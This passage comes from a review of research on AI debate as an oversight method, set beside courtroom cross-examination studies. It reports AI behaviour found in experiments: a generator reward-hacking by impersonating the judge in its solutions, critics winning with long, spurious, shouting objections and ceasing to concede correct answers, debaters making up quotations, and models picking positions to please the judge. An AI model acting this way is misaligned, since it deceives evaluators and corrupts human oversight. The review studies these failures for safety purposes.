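The extra text doesn't explain the gain. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairings, Elasky and colleagues added a second independent expert who wrote and defended another answer. This made no clear difference to the stronger judge and made the weaker one worse.

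The gain was smaller when the judge did better alone. In the first pairing, simpler instructions to the judge roughly halved the gain, to 7.3 points. Using the expert's model as the judge cut it to 3.3, and both changes together left 1.9 points, too few to distinguish from chance. The score with a critic stayed between 83 and 85 throughout, while the score without one rose from 69 to 82, so the critic raised a weak judge to roughly the level a strong judge reached alone.

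All these scores depend on the hidden tests being correct. Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried debate on another collection of programming tasks, and judges accepted far more programs that failed the tests than they did without debate. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January that gives ten dates, but the test accepted only nine, so judges who approved a program with ten dates counted as mistaken.

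### Whether the judge did its own checking

Elasky and colleagues think that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its objection as a claim to check.

The table is consistent with the requirement that the critic be better than the judge. In the three pairings that improved, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did alone. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, so its opinion added little.

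Wentworth and his commenters disagree about whether checking is easier than producing. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems and assessed 76% to 91% of answers correctly. But it also had this advantage in the pairings where debate failed. A judge gains from a critic that checks answers better than the judge does, and even a critic that is good at checking may not do that.

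To see whether judges checked objections, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model read transcripts and note whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the program on a new input. The three judges that gained had done such work nearly every time. The gpt-oss judge often checked when it heard only the expert, but much less often once a critic had spoken. It then tended to summarise what the two sides had said and choose between them.

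One of the judge's mistakes involved a program a few lines long. For an input of 0, the program should have printed 1 but printed 4. The critic identified this input, though it wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge replied with a table in which the program treated 0 as a special case and printed 1. The judge could have found that the program has no such special case by reading three lines, but it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

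So a judge can fail to check an objection even when checking it would be easy. More teaching from the opponent might not fix this failure, which differs from that of a juror who doesn't know what a control group is for.

The evidence that checking matters is weaker than it looks. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairings are too few to separate the effect of either condition from that of the models' general ability. And a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well in the three successful pairings, where the judge's errors (12%, 8% and 19%) were close to the critic's (11%, 9% and 22%). Copying would have gained nothing in the other two, so a better critic alone could explain the whole pattern.

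Checking should matter more when the critic has a reason to mislead, and this critic had none. The measurements of checking are also somewhat uncertain, because no person verified the Claude model's notes and one of the judges it assessed was another Claude Opus model.

A judge can also appear to check while making things up. In one debate, the expert and the critic both correctly said a program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above made that impossible. Elasky and colleagues suspect that instructing the judge to verify the program independently encouraged it to invent a fault.

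Critics made similar mistakes. One left out a step when tracing a correct program, got the wrong result, and repeated the faulty trace after the expert pointed out the omission. Critics objected to right answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates, but in fewer than 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues think a false trace can look convincing to a judge who isn't running the program, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several examples the judge can see.

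On the puzzles, judges more often failed by checking the wrong thing. In at least 89% of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer, they had adopted the expert's rule and checked the expert's own examples without testing the rule properly. The juror who questions the psychologist closely about how she scored the 12 men, but never asks about other men, makes the same mistake.

Other research suggests that deference is common among AI judges. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges moved towards scores supposedly given by someone else, even when instructed to ignore them, and in which AI models reviewing code missed more flaws after being falsely told it was safe. But it cites another experiment in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so deference depends on the form of the signal. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers told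 AI judges that an expert had confirmed a mistake in another system's work. Some judges kept the same evidence as before but read it less favourably to fit the supposed expert's claim, so their transcripts would still appear to show plenty of checking.

### Why replies added nothing

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, all of the benefit came from the critic's opening objection. When they removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and their scores didn't measurably change. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

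This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which successive replies narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. But a counterexample to a program needs no narrowing, because a capable judge can check it by tracing the program on the supplied input. The critic was also trying to be right, so it seldom raised a bad objection for the expert's reply to expose.

Replies may help a judge more when it can't do the tracing itself. In an experiment described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened a judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Extra rounds helped this judge more than they helped the ordinary one. In some debates, the critic easily swayed the judge by making up quotations or falsely claiming that the expert had misread the question. An expert who can reply has some chance of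 correcting such claims.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate by persuasion is too demanding for a weak judge. It proposes a different remedy, in which the two AI models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This could save the judge a lot of work, provided the models have some reason to cooperate.

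### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on claims that are harder to check. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten subjects such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged one debate.

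Before the debate, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) chose the true statement. Afterwards, 53 did (57.6%), a statistically significant rise. Among another 80 people, who took part in consultancies, the number who chose correctly fell from 41 to 39.

The pattern of switching suggests that the debate group's improvement was not just due to people changing answers at random, which could have produced some improvement because the group started below 50%. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong changed to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who had been right changed to the wrong one (11%). After a consultancy, in which people heard one expert, the figures were 16 of 39 (41%) and 18 of 41 (44%), so people were about as likely to be talked out of the right answer as into it. Their average confidence also rose more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for people who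 read debates.

Even so, 57.6% is not much better than chance, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges of unfamiliar science.

In another test, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for instance, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6% answered their question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the new one correctly. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may not reflect any carry-over, though Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit extends to related questions.

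Combining judges' votes helped more. Carro and colleagues put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no measurable further improvement.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people know little about exascale computers and can easily give up a guess about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose a subject on which people had firmer views. They asked 34 people who held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them to judge claims about the disease. The AI experts worked from reference sources, while the judges could only read the arguments and ask questions.

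Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Although the net change after consultancies was small, many judges switched answers. Those who began with the right answer and met a consultant arguing against it kept it only 49% of the time, while those who began with the wrong answer and met a consultant arguing for the right one switched 75% of the time. Judges had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but a single confident expert could often talk them out of a correct belief.

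Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, where the AI had no opponent, and in 8.6% of debates. After the discussion, this group was 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For the sceptical group, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant, partly because sceptics also improved after consultancies. In a later version of the research, which added claims about climate change, debate's overall advantage was 4 to 10 points.

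AI judges gave less consistent results on questions of this kind. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the beliefs and background of each human participant, it answered correctly after 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% without that information. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

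Some of these models also judged debates after they were told to hold a false belief about the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true statement 4% of the time before a debate and 20% of the time after, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. The instruction asked the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its belief may only have been following the instruction more literally.

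Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges new information, and less when it has to overturn what they already believe. They also think the ability gap between judge and debaters may need to be moderate, as Kenton and colleagues' results implied. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, and Gemma 3 may be too weak to evaluate their arguments. Human judges fit this explanation less well, since they presumably knew the least about these subjects and still benefited.

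## When persuasion beats truth

An opponent can also lead a judge away from the right answer. Even in the debates about unfamiliar science, which helped people overall, a few people switched from a true statement to a false one. Suppose the harassment psychologist's study is sound and does include a control group. The employer's lawyer could still fluster her until she seemed unsure of her own results, or the employer's expert could present a weaker case more impressively. Some jurors might need no persuading because they already believe that suggestive material affects no one. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

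### A truthful witness who gives way

Most experiments on how questioning affects a witness's accuracy concern eyewitnesses, especially children. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews them. In the best-known experiment, from 2003, Zajac and Hayne took children aged five and six on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what had happened there, ended with four yes-or-no questions, and filmed the replies. Eight months after that, the children watched the film, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether or not the answers were right. For example, the interviewer might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that this hadn't happened and that someone had told the child to say it. Most of these challenges came directly from court transcripts.

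Most of the children (85%) changed at least one answer, and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as an incorrect one, and their final answers were about as accurate as guesses. This was true even of children who had originally answered every question correctly.

Children aged nine and ten did better when Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment in 2006. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers, and their accuracy fell considerably. Questioning can change a larger share of wrong answers than right ones and still lower accuracy, because most witnesses start out mostly right. Suppose a child gets 80 answers out of 100 right, then changes 43% of those and 60% of the wrong ones (an invented figure). About 46 right answers remain and 12 wrong ones become right, so the child's score falls from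 80 to 58.

Simply repeating questions also lowers accuracy. O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original questions a second time, and found that cross-examination lowered accuracy several times as much. Part of the problem is that witnesses may not realise when they have misunderstood a question. In another experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, when children and adolescents thought they had understood a question phrased in lawyers' language, they had actually understood it only 54% of the time.

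Adults also change their testimony under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. About four weeks later, each student was cross-examined by a trainee barrister who knew that changes to four particular points would help a fictitious client. 73% of the students changed at least one of these points, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. Some students had earlier discussed the theft with a partner who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different video, and this had made their first accounts less accurate. After the cross-examination, Valentine and Maras found no difference in accuracy between these students and the rest. The study could have missed a difference because it had so few participants, but the questioning may have removed the advantage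 of the witnesses who were initially more accurate.

Kebbell and Giles found in 2000 that adults answered leading questions as accurately as simple ones, but made more mistakes when a question contained a "not". Other researchers have found that leading questions do reduce accuracy, so the harm probably depends on the wording and on how sure the witness is.

Evidence is mixed on whether the damage lasts. In one experiment reviewed by Zajac and colleagues, someone who had been on the children's trip asked them the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children had apparently remembered the truth all along but stopped saying it. Segovia (2014), in *The Legal System and Memory for Analogue Traumatic Experiences*, found signs of lasting harm in adults who watched a film, answered questions, some of them misleading, and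 were cross-examined two days later. Their accuracy fell both in the interview and on a recognition test, and they misremembered the clips raised in cross-examination more often than the others.

### Whether giving way reveals anything

Cross-examination could still be defended if liars gave way more than truthful witnesses did. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) staged an event for 149 schoolchildren and coached some of them to lie about whether someone had done something wrong. Cross-examination drew the truth from the children coached to lie more effectively than repeating the original questions did. But it also led children who had truthfully reported the wrongdoing to retract their reports.

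Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, compared how cross-examination affected lying and truthful children. Children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent, and half the parents coached their child to report two activities that had never taken place. Under cross-examination, the lying children became more accurate and the truthful children became less accurate by a corresponding amount. A judge who saw a child back down could not have told from this whether the child's original account was true.

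These experimenters worked from scripts, but a lawyer can adapt each question to the last answer. When experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 young children without a script, many who had come to believe something false stopped believing it. The improvement was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising in such a small sample, but skilled questioning may still do more good than the scripted experiments suggest.

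The judge also has to interpret what the questioning brings out. For *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) filmed witnesses who had watched a man switch two bags and then picked either him or someone else out of a line-up. An experimenter told half of each group that they had chosen correctly, which tends to make people surer of what they saw. Another experimenter then cross-examined them about whether hearing this had influenced their testimony. By the end, 92% of the witnesses who had heard it accepted that it might have.

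Lebensfeld and Smalarz showed four of these testimonies to each of 128 people, half of whom saw the cross-examination as well as the original account. When nobody had told the witnesses they were right, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 33% of the mistaken ones. When someone had, viewers believed 68% and 57%. Seeing the cross-examination didn't help viewers tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones in this second group. Viewers who saw it believed 72% of the accurate witnesses and 61% of the mistaken ones, while those who saw only the original account believed 64% and 53%, a gap of 11 points in both cases.

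### What carries over to experts

An expert can rely on more than memory. The harassment psychologist can look up whether her study had a control group, and leading questions will not make her forget that it did. So the fall in accuracy among children at a police station is weak evidence of how often an expert would abandon a true statement of fact.

The admissions in Lebensfeld and Smalarz's experiment are closer to what happens to experts. A lawyer can ask the psychologist whether something other than the material could explain the men's behaviour. An honest scientist has to say yes, however good the study, because another explanation is always possible. The question therefore damages an honest expert more than a less scrupulous one, who can say no, unless the jury understands how little the admission means.

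A witness's manner can also mislead jurors. Lebensfeld and Smalarz cite several experiments in which jurors found confident eyewitnesses highly persuasive. An eyewitness's confidence can be a good guide to accuracy if the police record it immediately after a properly run line-up, but other influences may have raised it by the time of the trial. In 1981, Wells and colleagues staged a theft and told half of the witnesses to rehearse their answers because a defence lawyer would try to discredit them. Among witnesses who had identified the wrong person, those who had prepared were significantly more confident than those who had not.

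Experts also prepare for cross-examination. According to Zajac and colleagues, they too find it stressful and confusing, and a considerable literature covers how to answer calmly and confidently. A juror who takes composure as a sign of knowledge may be responding to the expert's experience of testifying. The eyewitness research is only an indirect guide here, since jurors may expect professionals to be composed and so give their composure less weight. But in an experiment by Kassin and colleagues, an insinuation damaged an expert even when the expert denied it, which suggests that jurors do judge experts by such impressions.

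Preparation is also the main remedy for witnesses who give way, and it seems to work. A practising barrister cross-examined 60 adults in a mock courtroom about a crime they had watched. Those who had read a booklet about cross-examination beforehand gave more correct answers and made fewer errors. But preparing a mistaken witness may produce the extra confidence that Wells and colleagues observed. Simpler questions would help without that side effect. The children's recovery after a week suggests that having a neutral person repeat the important questions at the end might do the same.

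AI debate avoids much of this problem by design. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, debaters answered in their own words and could not demand a yes-or-no answer from each other. An honest debater who admits that another explanation is possible can then say why it is unlikely.

### A false case that sounds better

A debater can also win by making its own side more appealing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories in which the author had settled who was guilty. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had read the story, and neither was allowed to make up facts. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

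For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues produced an ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In each altered debate, either the honest or the dishonest debater used one of four styles meant to exploit a known bias in human judgment, such as a tendency to be impressed by length or technical language. Both sides used the styles equally often, which let the researchers separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

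On average, a biasing style moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. If people would otherwise have split evenly, a debater using such a style would win about 59% of the time. The true average could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points. The estimates for individual styles ran from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone, since only a fraction of the participants saw each one. The experiment therefore shows that the styles work on average, but doesn't establish which ones work.

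Liu and colleagues also showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one of them moved towards the side using the style and none moved away. If a debate failed, they generated another. The 8.6 points therefore measure the style's effect in selected debates, and its effect in unselected ones is probably smaller. However, training a debater to win would also select for arguments that move judges.

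The styles were probably also more effective because the opponent could not respond to them. To keep the comparison clean, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the debater using the style. The opponent was still answering the ordinary version of the argument, so it never pointed out that a piece of reasoning was faulty or that a long passage added nothing, as it could in a real debate. Pointing this out might help judges resist the style, because the 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a biasing style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But some of them may have been quick to find fault with that side because they already disagreed with it.

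### The last word and the debater's own view

The order of speaking can favour one side regardless of its arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before a weaker AI judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker can answer everything the first has said and makes a final statement that the first cannot answer.

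In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people chose correctly 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% of the time when the dishonest one did. The honest debater spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the gap could come from an advantage in speaking first or from the first two stories being easier.

If both debaters write each round at the same time, as Michael and colleagues had them do for opening statements, neither gets the last word. The judge must still read one side first, so Carro and colleagues showed their judge each simultaneous debate in both orders and averaged the verdicts. This balances the effect of order over many debates, but a person reading a single debate would still be exposed to it.

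Carro and colleagues were mainly interested in Irving and colleagues' premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They pointed out that a debater assigned a false answer isn't lying if it believes the answer. To find out what each model believed, they asked it every question five times and then again in different words. They dropped any question on which a model's position changed with the wording, which left 145 of the 300.

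The models won more often when arguing for the position they had stated beforehand, which supports the premise. But when another AI model compared individual arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The debaters also tended to cite more evidence when arguing against their own view. Carro and colleagues suggest the effort of lying may produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt the comparison with human psychology holds.

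The judge's own opinions may also explain the wins. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, regardless of which models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' views, they would win more often when defending those views even if they argued no better. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the result also can't show that true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

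### Persuasion without an opponent

Seeing what happens without an opponent makes it easier to judge how much of this an opponent prevents. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to say false things.

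The first experiment had 123 students. In each student's last conversation, the model argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been very unsure about. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students' accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

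True arguments did persuade more often than false ones when students began with a firm opinion. The first conversation always concerned a question the student had answered very confidently. Across the first two experiments, the model persuaded 84% of the students whose answer was wrong and 57% of those whose answer was right. Students who knew something about the question could apparently use that knowledge to resist a false argument. When students knew little, as judges usually do when they need an expert, a false argument worked as well as a true one.

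The consultancies on unfamiliar science had a similar result, but people who read debates on the same subjects gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. The difference suggests that an opponent can give the truth an advantage that the judge's own knowledge does not.

### Remedies for a polished falsehood

Jones and colleagues found one remedy that clearly changed how much people trusted a lone adviser, which was to tell them the right answer after each conversation. In their third experiment, 420 students each had four conversations with a model, and some were told the right answer after each one. In a fifth conversation, the model argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. A model that had been wrong all four times persuaded 21% of the students who had been told the right answers and 48% of those who had not.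 Without this feedback, a model that had been right all four times persuaded 38%.

But feedback can also lead students to trust a model when it is wrong. A model that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 67% of the students who had received feedback to give up a correct answer. A dishonest expert could build trust on easy questions and use it on the one that mattered. Feedback also requires questions with known answers, as do the track records that Goldman recommends.

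In the same experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation with the model adopted its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line statement of it. Giving a judge less argument may therefore reduce the damage a persuasive expert can do, though it would also remove good explanations. A possible compromise is to give the judge only verified quotations, since Khan and colleagues' AI judges did better in the hidden-passage experiments with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

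Liu and colleagues propose a checklist that would have judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. They note that similar measures have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent with one another. But judges who agree can still be wrong, and nobody has tested whether a checklist makes people more accurate in these debates.

They also suggest directing judges towards physical evidence. Of the 242 people who explained their choice, those who focused on such evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, who wrote about things like motive and opportunity. The difference may partly reflect which story people read, because a story in which a footprint gives the culprit away would lead more people both to mention physical evidence and to choose correctly.

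### A judge who already favours the wrong answer

Sometimes judges already lean toward the wrong answer, so the dishonest side has little persuading to do. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a mistaken intuition contributed to more than a quarter of the judges' errors. Liu and colleagues made such errors likely by using as the wrong answer the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of each story had most often thought guilty. Their participants seem to have been right only a little over half the time.

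Letting debaters choose their side may make the problem worse. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues gave a model a description of the judge, written to suggest that the judge would disagree with the model, and asked it to choose a position to defend. The models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed likely to hold. Expecting an opponent didn't reliably discourage this. Two models switched more often when they expected to argue alone, but the two GPT models switched more often when they expected a debate.

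This weakens the case for Roger's proposal to let an AI adviser pick the answer it finds easiest to defend, because that answer may be the one the judge already believes. A simple remedy is to tell the debaters nothing about the judge. Carro and colleagues' models rarely gave up their own view when they had no description of the judge. Over a long exchange, though, a debater could infer the judge's views from the judge's questions.

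A judge who starts with a wrong intuition can still be corrected. The students in Jones and colleagues' first conversations had been very sure of their wrong answers, and most changed their minds after a few minutes of hearing the case for the right one. So the judge needs to hear that case in full, unlike the judges who ended Michael and colleagues' debates after one round. Choosing judges who enjoy effortful thinking may also help, since Jones and colleagues found that such people were the best at resisting persuasion, but that resistance would be a handicap if the judge started with the wrong answer.

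Combining several people's votes is less dependable, even though it raised accuracy in the debates about unfamiliar science. If three judges each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority will be right 65% of the time. If a shared intuition lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 35% of the time, and adding more judges with the same intuition will lower that figure further.

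## Whether truth gains as debaters become more skilled

As debaters become more skilled, they should ask better questions, but they should also get better at defending lies under questioning. Whether debate keeps working as models become more capable depends on whether the honest or the dishonest side gains more. If the honest side does, judges will become more accurate as debaters improve, even if the judges themselves learn nothing. If the dishonest side does, a procedure that works with today's models will fail with later ones, whose answers will be the hardest for people to check.

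### Rating the honest and dishonest sides separately

Khan and colleagues tested this on the hidden-passage task by creating debaters of different strengths. As in their experiment with human judges, they mainly used best-of-N selection, which keeps the most persuasive of N drafts. They also had some debaters revise their arguments after criticism, which helped less. This gave them 20 debaters from four language models, which they had argue against one another in a tournament.

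They scored the tournament with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings *A* and *B*, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The difference between the two shows how much the truth helps. A debater should win 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 76% with a lead of 200. Suppose a weak model rates 50 when honest and 0 when dishonest, and a strong one rates 400 and 200. The judge should be right 57% of the time when two copies of the weak model debate, and 76% of the time with two copies of the strong one, even though the strong model's dishonest rating is 200 points higher than the weak model's.

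Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. On a separate set of questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

Unlike in debate, judges became less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive, because best-of-N selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The same should have been true of debaters, but honest debaters gained more than dishonest ones, so having an opponent probably made the difference.

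Whether truth gains also depends on the kind of skill. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations, so the ratings partly measured how well a debater used the story, which favours the honest side. The trend also came largely from differences between language models, because the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than the number of drafts did.

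### Debaters trained by self-play

Best-of-N selection can only choose among arguments a model would already write, whereas training can teach the model new ones, including new tricks. Anthropic (2023) trained versions of its Claude 2 model to write arguments the judge preferred. The debaters became more convincing, but judge accuracy did not clearly rise with their skill. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when the researchers also trained the judge on questions with known answers. It was seriously affected when one debater was stronger than the other, which supports Irving and colleagues' view that debate needs evenly matched opponents.

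Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a fairly small model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, through self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself and learns from the results. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the training made it more likely to write the kind that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments, partly so that it wouldn't believe every consultant.

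By the end of training, the debater beat an earlier version of itself 82.5% of the time, and judge accuracy had risen by 4 percentage points. The debater trained without being told which answers were correct. After similar training, consultants persuaded the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater's speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debater's improvement also carried over to a second judge that was not used in training. The consultant's improvement carried over much less reliably, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned the weaknesses of the judge it was trained with.

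Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether the debaters' replies to each other affected the judge's accuracy. They showed the judge two consultants side by side, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's case. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Hearing both sides without rebuttal therefore accounted for seven of the nine points between debate and consultancy. Training had made the debaters better at finding evidence, but there was little sign that exposing an opponent's errors influenced the judge.

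Arnesen and colleagues caution that the link between skill and accuracy in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiment is unclear among debaters at the level of GPT-4. A 4-point gain with a much weaker debater doesn't show what happens above that level.

### Training a model against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, is the most informative test so far. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI model tries a task many times and is rewarded according to the verdicts of another model, the judge. The danger is *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better. For example, if the judge tends to accept solutions that sound authoritative, the model will learn to sound authoritative.

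The DeepMind team trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model acted both as a generator, which solved a problem and presented its solution, and as a critic, which read a solution and wrote an objection. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the final answer was correct. It voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge did not learn during the experiment, so any weakness it had at the start remained open to exploitation throughout.

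The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, which put the judge in the position of someone assessing a more capable expert. The team compared debate with two other training methods. In one, the judge saw the generator's solution with no critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gave an approximate upper limit on what training could achieve. The team otherwise used the key only to measure progress.

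It tracked reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the key. Suppose the judge accepts *a* right answers and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong answers and rejects *d*. The measure is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)),

which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts carry no information. Imagine 100 solutions, 70 of them right. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives 0.63. Later the generator is no better at mathematics but more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The share of solutions it accepts has climbed from 75% to 94%, which looks like progress to anyone without the key, while the measure has fallen to 0.29.

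Something like this happened in training without a critic. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic into its solutions, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

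### A higher peak and a more reliable judge

At its best, the generator trained by debate solved 74.7% of problems it had not trained on. Without a critic, the best figure was 72.6%, and with the answer key it was 77.3%. Training on true answers was therefore worth 4.67 percentage points more than training on the judge's verdicts alone, and debate gained 2.11 of those points:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

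That percentage is rough, because a small change in any of the three figures would change it a lot. The team ran the training with the answer key only once. If another run had peaked at 76%, debate would have recovered 63% of the gap.

The team considers it more important that debate kept the judge reliable for much longer and that the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The peak figures compare each method at its best point, which researchers can find only if they have the answers. Without them, they would see the reward rising and keep training past the peak. A method that stays near its peak is then more useful than one whose peak is two points higher but doesn't last.

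The comparison was not quite even, however. To keep training with two roles stable, the team made each update to the model a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained it to solve problems. Slower learning could by itself delay reward hacking. Slower learning is less likely to explain why a reply from the generator helped the judge that the team had deliberately weakened. With the weakened judge and a reply, the generator became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no reply.

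In a further test, the team prompted the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. Later in training it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because a correct solution was the easier way to win. This also happened without a critic, but debate again led to higher accuracy and a more reliable judge. The team calls it a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

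### A critic that wins by length

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. According to the team's post about the research, the generator's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because a generator that loses whether it is right or wrong can't learn from the verdicts. Khan and colleagues had found the same bias when debaters told to write longer arguments earned higher ratings.

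The DeepMind team penalised objections that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic could still reason privately at any length. The limit kept the contest balanced but did not make the critic honest. Some objections identified steps that the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The critic also used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The paper cites concurrent research in which critics likewise learned to exploit a judge with spurious objections.

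In most runs, Elasky and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding lowered its reward. The judge therefore lost the evidence that the critic's agreement had provided.

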